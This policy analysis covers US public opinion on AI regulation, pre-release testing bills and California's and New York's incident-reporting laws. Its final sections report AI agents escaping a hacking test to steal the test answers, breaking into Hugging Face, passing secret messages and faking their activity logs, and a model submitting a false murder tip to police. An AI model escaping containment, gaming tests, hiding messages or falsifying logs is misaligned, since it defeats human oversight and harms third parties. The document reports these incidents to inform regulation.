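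### Choosing between two proposals

Survey respondents who are asked only about safety can support it without giving anything up. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) instead made people choose between proposals for regulating AI. They ran a conjoint experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals, three pairs each on the workplace, policing and warfare, and chose one proposal from each pair.

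Every proposal had three features, and a computer picked each at random from two options:

| Feature | Options |
|---|---|
| Purpose | People's safety against AI harms, or technological innovation in AI |
| Who develops the rules | Government authorities, or technology firms |
| Where they apply | National level, or international level |

Because the features varied independently, proposals aimed at safety were on average the same as proposals aimed at innovation in every other respect. Any difference in how often people chose them must therefore come from the purpose or from chance. The researchers calculated what they call a marginal mean for each option:

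MM(option) = E[Y | the proposal has that option],

where Y is 1 if the person chose the proposal and 0 if not. It is the share of proposals with that option that people chose. If a feature made no difference, both its options would score 50 percent. Safety scored 12 percentage points more than innovation, or about 56 percent to 44.

That gap understates the preference. In about 43 percent of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so one had to win and the other lose whatever people thought of that purpose, which pulls both scores towards 50 percent. In the other 57 percent, the gap works out at about 21 points (0.12 / 0.57), so roughly 60 percent of choices went to safety and 40 percent to innovation.

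People also leaned towards governments over technology firms and towards international over national rules, but only by roughly 3 points each, about a quarter of the preference for safety. Some people were not reading closely, since about 39 percent failed a demanding attention check and people chose whichever proposal came first 56 percent of the time. Neither problem creates a false preference for safety, because both purposes came first equally often and the preferences were slightly stronger among people who passed the check.

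The 2,012 Americans, like the British and the Germans, had one of the strongest preferences for safety. They also preferred rules made by governments to those made by technology firms, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. The safety preference was weaker in India, and in China it was too small to distinguish from chance.

Lundgren and Tallberg found no difference between people on the left and right in how strongly they preferred government regulation, although they had predicted a stronger preference on the left. Left-right position did not predict general support for regulating AI either. Attitudes to AI mattered much more. The preference for safety was stronger among people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them badly.

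The preference for safety therefore seems to follow people's general stance on AI more than their politics. But the lack of a left-right effect is limited evidence about American parties. The researchers placed people from left to right by their views on income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, rather than by how they vote. The proposals also had no sponsors, so participants had no party to follow.

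In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, Wang (2026) registered an experiment in August that could show whether group loyalties affect these opinions. Participants think about their economic group, their cultural group or neither, then answer questions on AI policy and divide $100 among four organisations. With 600 to 800 participants, Wang expects to detect a difference in how opposing groups react only if it reaches about half a standard deviation, nearly twice the initial effect of party cues in the panel study.

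Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment did not cover frontier models, and "people's safety" is a purpose without any specific requirements. A respondent could choose it every time and still oppose licensing. In Carmines and Stimson's terms, the choice between safety and innovation is much closer to an easy issue than a hard one. The same method would suit the hard questions if the experiment varied who tests a model, how soon a company must report an incident, and whether an authority can block a release.

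### Slowing down and falling behind China

Opponents of strict American AI rules often argue that such rules would give China the lead in AI. Change Research, a polling company, asked 2,702 registered voters about this trade-off in April 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority wanted stricter rules "even if it means potentially ceding the lead in AI to China". Republicans were more opposed than other voters, but more of them favored the stricter rules than opposed them.

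A Politico poll in September found less willingness to risk falling behind. According to the results quoted in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to "slow down and potentially fall behind". Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead of other countries.

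The two questions describe different sacrifices. A voter can support stricter rules and hope that American companies will still win, because losing the lead is only a possible side effect. In the Politico question, slowing down is the policy itself. "Fall behind" also sounds worse than giving up a lead, because giving up a lead might leave the two countries level.

Events between April and September may also have mattered. Ortutay and Sanders report that leaders of AI companies had called for a slowdown and that Trump had pushed back, citing China. By September, then, "slow down" was a proposal the president opposed. But Trump and Senator Ted Cruz had already made the China argument against regulation, as Swartz notes, so Republicans answering in April also had a party cue.

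*Trump and AI* polled voters in the same week that Politico published its results. It asked them to choose between safety and innovation, without mentioning China or slowing down. Voters chose safety by 76 percent to 12, and Republicans did so by 73 to 18. This result is much more lopsided than Politico's, and timing can hardly explain the difference. The wording probably accounts for much of it, although the polls also used different samples.

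People give competition with China less weight when they rate goals one at a time. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China. But in an earlier Change Research survey, from March 2025, a majority supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's AI development. A majority also preferred stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive.

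Most voters want both, so a lot depends on whether a measure seems to force a choice. Of the four measures, licensing is the most likely to seem that way, because it can delay a model, and incident reporting is the least likely. Supporters of a reporting law who talk about slowing AI down would invite an objection that doesn't fit their proposal.

### From worry to support for a measure

Brodeur and colleagues measured both beliefs and policy support, which makes it possible to compare the two. Their 2,142 American participants read a text about AI's benefits for the environment, a text about its energy use and emissions, or nothing. They gave their beliefs about AI's effect on the environment, and their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, on scales from -100 to 100. The control group averaged 8.5 on the first scale and 41.7 on the second. The texts changed these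 scores, and support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling, by the following number of points:

| Text | Belief that AI helps the environment | Support for regulation | Support for the subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | +20.5 | -4.2 | +15.4 |
| Negative | -29.4 | +5.4 | -6.3 |

The negative text changed beliefs more than five times as much as it changed support for regulation, and the positive text's effect on that support could be due to chance. It made almost no difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. Many people already favoured regulation, possibly for reasons unrelated to the environment, so new information about energy use could add less support.

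The subsidy is an exception, because the positive text raised support for it nearly as much as it raised optimism. That text was mostly about saving energy in buildings, which is what the subsidy was for. The negative text was about AI in general, and Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this mismatch may explain its weaker effect on support for the subsidy.

Battiston and colleagues' results fit the same explanation. Participants picked their preferred policies from a list of nine. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for constraints on big technology companies, for redistribution and for education, by similar amounts. This suggests that reading about the subject made people favour action of most kinds. A statement's content mattered more for policies close to its message. The optimistic and balanced statements, which promised to promote AI, raised support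 for innovation tax credits by 3.3 and 3.6 points. People who read the pessimistic statement supported a tax on robots more than those who read the optimistic one.

If public opinion on frontier AI works the same way, general alarm will do little to build support for any particular rule, and a message will build the most support for a testing law when it describes a danger the tests could detect. Researchers would need to check this using actual testing proposals and including opponents' arguments.

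Support for safety measures may not require alarm either. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 73 percent were concerned about human survival, so at least 13 percent supported the standards without sharing that concern. They may have been thinking of fraud or faulty products, or have believed that powerful companies should not set their own standards. They could keep supporting a well-designed rule even if fear of extinction faded.

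## Evaluations: testing models before release

Developers run most tests of their models' dangerous abilities. Government institutes and private auditors run others or check the developers' work. Rules differ on what happens after a bad result, and many poll questions don't mention this.

In the United States, developers decide whether to let the government test their models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models under agreements with individual companies. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often hand over a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, which shows what the model could do for someone who got around them. CAISI can report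 a bad result to the developer and other agencies, but the developer decides what to do.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 added a second voluntary route. It gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), by another law firm, Skadden, advises developers to allow for a government access period of up to 30 days. The order explicitly says it does not create mandatory licensing or preclearance, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes. It was still contentious, and BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes it as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump rejected hours before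 he was due to sign it in May.

A law can go further by making testing compulsory. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill of June 2026, would require the largest developers to assess their models for catastrophic risks and publish a report by the time of release. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, but customers, journalists and regulators could see its reasons for doing so. The strictest rules keep a model off the market until it passes the tests, which makes testing part of a licensing system.

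| Kind of testing | Who has to take part | What follows a bad result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nobody | The developer decides, often in private | CAISI's agreements |
| Mandatory, with publication | Developers above a threshold | The developer decides, but others can see the findings | The Great American AI Act |
| Able to stop a release | Anyone who wants to sell the product | The product stays off the market | Approval of new medicines |

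### Two institutes and their new names

Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes under earlier governments, and both took "safety" out of the name in 2025.

Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the AI Security Institute's new name at a security conference in February. He wrote to a parliamentary committee's chair that the name "better reflects" a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025). His ministry called the change a "reset" in its press release (DSIT, 2025).

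The institute changed some of its work but kept testing models. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* reports that it gained a team on criminal misuse and would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. In a statement published by Parallel Parliament (2025), a minister promised tests of both open and closed models and said that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The risk of losing control of AI, which many people associate with the word "safety", therefore stayed within the institute's remit.

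On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. The Commerce Department's announcement, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), called the new body "Pro-Innovation" and "Pro-Science". In a statement quoted by CIO Dive, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The old institute never had the power to limit anyone, so he was mostly objecting to what it stood for.

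CAISI stayed within NIST and became the industry's main government contact for testing, according to NIST (2025). Its evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and it would also look for foreign influence through rival countries' AI systems, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports.

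Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, said the core mission had continued under a new name. Carvao (2025), in an opinion article, saw a real turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation and speed. Later events favour MacKenzie's view on the testing itself. The institute's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were still running in May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones. But Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI had renegotiated the older agreements to fit the administration's instructions, which partly supports Carvao's view.

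The order of events makes it hard to show that the new name saved the American institute from a hostile government. The institute had already lasted more than four months under Trump with its old name, and the administration chose the new one itself, presumably after deciding to keep the body. The name may have made CAISI easier for Republicans to defend, as the institute was now their creation. Model capabilities probably mattered more, because the White House turned towards testing over cybersecurity in spring 2026, almost a year after the name changed.

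CAISI survived, but it was not put in charge. The June 2026 order gave other agencies the work of measuring hacking abilities. CAISI also has no statute of its own. A statute would protect it better than a name does, because without one a later commerce secretary could rename it again or close it.

### Polls on testing before release

The AI Policy Institute, a research and advocacy organisation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, a week after the executive order. *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) reports that 72 percent of Democrats and the same share of Republicans supported mandatory safety tests before release.

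The same poll asked whether people would support the government setting up a "formal review process" that the most advanced models must go through before wide release. Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports support from 76 percent of Democrats, 64 percent of Republicans and 63 percent of independents. Chance alone could produce a gap of roughly nine points in a poll of this size, so the 12-point gap between the parties is only modest evidence of a real difference. If the difference is real, Republicans may have been reacting to the mention of government.

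Mandatory testing was also one of the less popular ideas in the poll. 88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans supported a guaranteed off switch, and nearly as many said that companies shouldn't build powerful AI until they can control it. An off switch is a little easier to agree with than testing, but testing is closer to something a legislature could enact.

In July, *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported a survey that found strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and a government-designed test. Republican support for an agency is more surprising, because Republican state legislators had been much less willing than Democrats to expand the government's capacity in AI. But people who support an agency and a test may still disagree about whether a model that fails should stay off the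 market.

The AI Policy Institute has a stake in its results. *New Polling* describes the institute's purpose as educating policymakers and the public about the "urgent need" for oversight, and its sister organisation lobbies for AI policies. This is no reason to dismiss its numbers. The institute recruits people through web panels and weights the answers by characteristics such as education and past vote, as many commercial pollsters do. Its surveys can show that most people accept an idea when it is described to them, whether the parties differ on the same wording, and, if the wording stays the same, how answers change over time.

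However, the sponsor of an advocacy poll chooses which ideas to ask about, how to describe them and which results to promote. Respondents usually hear a rule's benefit in its name, as in "safety tests", and nothing about its drawbacks. A lobbyist can use such a poll to show a senator that voters won't punish a vote for testing today, but not what voters would think after six weeks of hostile advertising.

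### After hearing both sides

*Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, comes closer to testing that. It polled 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025. Respondents read a briefing on what AI does and what worries people about it, then a proposal to test new AI programs before anyone could use them for decisions that greatly affect people's lives, such as loans, hiring and medical insurance. The government or an approved independent body would run the tests, and a program that failed "would not be approved for general use".

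Before giving a verdict, respondents rated five arguments for the proposal and five against, in alternation. Most people found each of the opposing arguments at least somewhat convincing:

| Argument against testing | All (%) | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government should wait for clear evidence of a problem | 60 | 57 | 65 |
| Industry can test its products faster and as well | 64 | 60 | 69 |
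| Existing law already makes companies liable for harm | 62 | 60 | 66 |
| Companies that harm their customers will lose them | 59 | 54 | 66 |
| Federal officials could build their own bias into the tests | 69 | 69 | 73 |

More respondents, 77 to 84 percent, found the arguments in favour convincing. In the end, 79 percent supported the proposal, including 84 percent of Republicans, 81 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of independents. Republicans found every objection more convincing than Democrats did, but they were at least as likely to support the tests.

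This is the best available evidence that support for testing could last, because people had just read what the proposal would do and the main objections to it, and they knew that a failed test would have consequences. Ignorance doesn't seem to explain their support, which was 93 percent among people with postgraduate degrees and 75 percent among those who had not gone beyond high school. Independents, who had heard the least about AI, were also the least supportive.

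The survey has weaknesses. In the first pair of arguments, 83 percent found the case for testing convincing and 60 percent the case against, so at least 43 percent found both convincing. Some of them may have weighed the two sides carefully, but others may agree with most things they read, like the Louisianans who accepted opposite statements about who chose the textbooks. The survey didn't measure opinions before people read the arguments, so it can't show how many changed their minds. Its briefing also compared AI tests with drug trials, a familiar and reassuring example.

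The proposal also concerned programs that make decisions about people, and the tests covered legal compliance, privacy, security and bias. Someone who wants a bank's software checked for unfair lending might have no view on testing a frontier model for knowledge of biological weapons. The survey shows that support holds up against arguments, but respondents heard nothing about which party supported the proposal, so it doesn't show how support would fare against party cues.

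The Program for Public Consultation later surveyed people in competitive states and districts about AI and 13 other topics. Its *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) reports that majorities of both parties agreed on 82 policies in every one of those places. This is weak evidence of how often the parties agree in general, because the researchers had picked policies that won support from both parties in earlier surveys. But it suggests that the agreement isn't confined to safe seats.

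### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would put their name to a bill overriding state AI laws. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had unprecedented hacking abilities.

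The draft's frontier rules applied mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* sets out how its testing system would work:

1. The developer writes and publishes a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks and decides whether to use or release a model.
2. By the time it releases a new model, it publishes a report with its risk assessments and the steps it took to reduce the risks.
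3. It hires a private auditor, licensed by CAISI, with enough access to the company's materials to check that it follows its framework and that the framework is adequate.
4. The auditor reports to CAISI, and can refer violations to the US attorney general or to state attorneys general who have asked for referrals.

Breaking the transparency rules could have cost a developer up to $1 million a day. The draft would also have given CAISI a basis in law and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. In return, it would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years.

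Congress had already considered preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, and a later attempt to put preemption into the annual defence bill also failed, according to AI Tool Briefing's *Great American AI Act*. Opposition was less unanimous than the vote suggests, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, voted to remove it once it was going to lose.

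Trump then backed the preemption of state AI laws in a December 2025 executive order, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM. An executive order can't override state laws by itself, but the administration can challenge them in court. Pillsbury, another law firm, reports that the Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Anyone who had followed these fights had a view of preemption before Obernolte and Trahan attached testing to it.

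### Objections to the testing and to the package

Most of the draft's critics attacked preemption. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) describes an unusual mix of them. Chip Roy, a very conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". The leaders of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union called the bill a "giveaway to the AI industry". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, supported the private auditors but wanted the states to keep the lead on AI.

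NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected to the testing as an "aggressive auditing regime" that could expose trade secrets. The consumer group Public Citizen wanted stronger enforcement of the testing and doubted that the government would have enough staff for it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI rules, was already running advertisements in Massachusetts when the draft appeared. The advertisements urged Trahan "to oppose a ban on state AI legislation", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A viewer could easily have learned that Trahan's bill banned AI laws but not that it required audits. Someone who heard only from NetChoice would have thought the bill a heavy burden on AI companies. The same audits could look like a favour to the industry or an attack on it, depending on who described the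 bill.

Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced a revised version of the frontier rules as the FRONTIER Act. Comparing the reactions to the two versions gives some idea of what the critics had disliked. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes the new bill, which differs from the draft in these ways:

| Subject | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
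| Who needs an outside audit | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Who needs a licensed auditor to judge whether their precautions are adequate | The same developers | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Where audit findings go | CAISI, and states that ask | A new Commerce official, and for yearly compliance audits also the public, with redactions |
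| State laws it overrides | Laws aimed at the development of AI models | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |
| How long it overrides them | Three years | No end date |

The new thresholds make sense because a company can spend billions on a frontier model before earning much from it. The July bill also lets the commerce secretary suspend a model in an emergency.

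Several safety groups now praised the bill. In *What They're Saying*, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI calls it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", and a policy director at an institute for AI auditing credits its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions". Trahan's office chose these quotations, so they don't represent opinion as a whole. The technology industry group TechNet was less enthusiastic, calling the June draft a "constructive starting point" and saying it looked forward to more discussion of the new bill.

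The safety groups, then, had mostly objected to the package, while the industry groups disliked the testing. But the sponsors narrowed preemption and strengthened the audits at the same time, so the praise doesn't show which change mattered more. Preemption remained a problem. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would override state laws immediately, although a market of licensed auditors could take years to develop.

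Testing wouldn't necessarily do better in a separate bill. Obernolte had wanted preemption from the start, and the audits helped make it acceptable to Democrats. Dropping preemption would please the unions and safety groups but give Republicans and the industry less reason to accept the audits.

The FRONTIER Act has three sponsors from each party, the kind of divided support that kept people's attention on content in the energy experiment. But the sponsors support it for different reasons. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), the Republican Scott Franklin praises the bill for sparing smaller companies "unnecessary federal red tape", while the Democrat Suhas Subramanyam describes a "four-alarm fire" and calls the bill "only the first step". Jacobson and colleagues found a similar pseudo-consensus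 in the states, where Democrats supported a weak rule as a beginning and Republicans supported it as a limit.

The House sent the bill to committee in July. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Voters have therefore not yet seen the parties vote for or against mandatory testing on the House floor.

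### Missed dangers, captured testers and false reassurance

Even people who worry about frontier models have reasons to distrust testing. A test can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous, but it can't prove that the model is unable to do it, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way. The Program for Public Consultation gave its respondents a similar argument, that tests examine only a program's outputs and can't cover every possible one. It used this to argue for giving the government information about how companies train their programs, which 74 percent supported. Weak tests can be a reason to give testers more access, as developers already do when they lend CAISI models without safeguards.

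More access doesn't help if the tests come too late. When the FRONTIER Act appeared, its Republican sponsor Erin Houchin said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. A check just before release would not prevent such an accident. The bill partly addresses this by requiring developers' frameworks to cover internal use of models too, so the phrase "pre-release testing", which polls well, describes only part of what supporters want.

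A second worry is that the testers will come to serve the companies they test. CAISI depends on developers' goodwill for access, and private auditors depend on developers for fees. An auditor with a reputation for harsh reports may struggle to find clients. The June draft also protected auditors from lawsuits over losses caused by models they had audited, which removed one reason for auditors to be careful.

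The U.S. House of Representatives' July bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), bars a developer and the auditor doing its yearly compliance audit from having a financial interest in each other. Licensed auditors must disclose their funding sources. They lose their licence if a model they verified turns out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe, unless they had identified the problem and the developer had ignored their advice. This gives auditors a strong reason to report problems in writing. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, and the government may hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three firms can do the work.

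Conservatives may worry more about capture by officials. Of the five objections in the survey, respondents found the one about federal bias most convincing. Narrow tests are easier to defend against this objection, because it is harder to slip a political opinion into a test of whether a model can help make a nerve agent than into a test for bias. Both renamed institutes concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks, and this focus may protect them from suspicion of bias more than their new names do.

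People may treat a pass as a seal of approval. If auditors only check whether a developer follows its own framework, a company can pass by promising little. Americans for Responsible Innovation says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by setting minimum requirements for frameworks and requiring licensed auditors to judge whether the largest developers' precautions are adequate.

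The bill defines "adequate" to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model had a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. Its expected damage would be $1 billion, so it could meet the standard if its expected benefits were worth $2 billion. Many voters who heard that the model had passed its safety assessment would be surprised to learn those odds. Publishing the estimated risk alongside the verdict would correct their impression, but the bill allows redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety, and developers would most want to redact the most alarming estimates.

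## Incident reporting: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has required developers of frontier models to report serious incidents to the state since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, will do so from January 2027. Both laws also make the largest developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

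### Who must report what, and how fast

The table compares California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* with the European Union's AI Act.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same, for models with a link to New York | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
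| To whom | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds to believe an incident occurred | "Without undue delay" |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | None specified |
| What the state publishes | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | An anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | No regular summary |
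| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The two state laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. It can be any of four things:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this results in death or injury.
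2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control.

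Developers therefore do not have to report the theft of a model in itself. If a foreign government copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would have to tell California only once the theft had led to serious harm. Voters who hear that a law makes AI companies report serious incidents would probably assume it covers such a theft.

The report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue face the penalties, so a $1 million fine would be less than 0.2 percent of that revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but face no fine if they don't.

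The EU's threshold is much lower. A serious incident under the AI Act can be one death, serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A code of practice that most leading developers signed in 2025 gives them two days to report disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The theft of a model's weights counts as a cybersecurity breach under the code, even if nobody is hurt.

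### From an expert report to SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill, in 2024 and then asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended an approach called "trust but verify". Under this approach, companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the companies' claims (Ziosi et al., 2026, *Trust but Verify*).

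State senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, rebuilt SB 53 around this advice in July 2025, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. A California State Assembly analysis from that month shows that the bill then required yearly audits by outside firms, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. The final law dropped the audit requirement and only makes developers describe how they use outside assessors, if they do. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill.

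Anthropic endorsed SB 53 about three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI supported it only after he signed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). Democrats hold large majorities in both houses of California's legislature, so the bill's passage is weak evidence of how Republicans see it.

### What New York cut

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that it also required yearly safety reviews and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

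Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She reportedly threatened to replace its whole text with California's law or veto it. She reached a compromise with Alex Bores, the Democratic assemblyman who sponsored the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments the following March.

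The amendments removed the ban on dangerous releases and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent. They also narrowed the duty to report, which had originally covered events that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. Bores kept the 72-hour deadline and gained the new office, which developers will pay for. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the office can write further reporting rules, including on what companies must disclose after an incident.

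The state senate passed the amendments by 58 votes to 1, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. Democrats won 41 of the 63 seats at the last election, so at least 17 Republicans must have voted yes. The vote shows that both parties preferred the amended law to the original, but not that both wanted a reporting duty, because senators who disliked the RAISE Act also had good reason to vote for a bill that weakened it. Jacobson and colleagues found a similar pseudo-consensus in other states.

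### The hack that California didn't have to hear about

The first big test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attackers were its own models. The company had been testing their hacking abilities in a closed environment, and they had escaped onto the internet to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

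At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The public knew about it because Hugging Face and OpenAI had chosen to disclose it.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the law probably didn't cover the incident. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require serious harm, and nobody had been hurt. The fourth requires proof that the models deceived their developer, that the test wasn't designed to bring out this behaviour, and that the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition would be the hardest to meet. They also point out that the law is backwards, because a company must know what an incident means before it has to report it, which is what governments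 collect reports to find out.

Some of the evidence came out after the state had given its view. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public didn't know whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the research organisation METR reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This makes it much easier to argue that the models were deceptive, but not that catastrophic risk increased.

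The public doesn't know whether any company has reported a critical safety incident since SB 53 took effect. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the first yearly summary isn't due until January 2027. That summary may reveal little, because the state must remove names and combine cases, and with so few frontier developers, almost any detail could identify the company.

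### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

A smaller incident shows how the deadlines would work. Late on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had the model invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

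The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". No law seems to have required Anthropic to report the incident to a regulator:

| Law | Was a report required? | Deadline if it had been |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No. Nobody was hurt, and the model didn't deceive its developer | 13 October |
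| RAISE Act, as amended | No. It has the same definition and wasn't yet in force | 1 October |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | Probably not | 1 October |
| EU AI Act | Probably not, because there was no serious harm | 13 October, under the code of practice |

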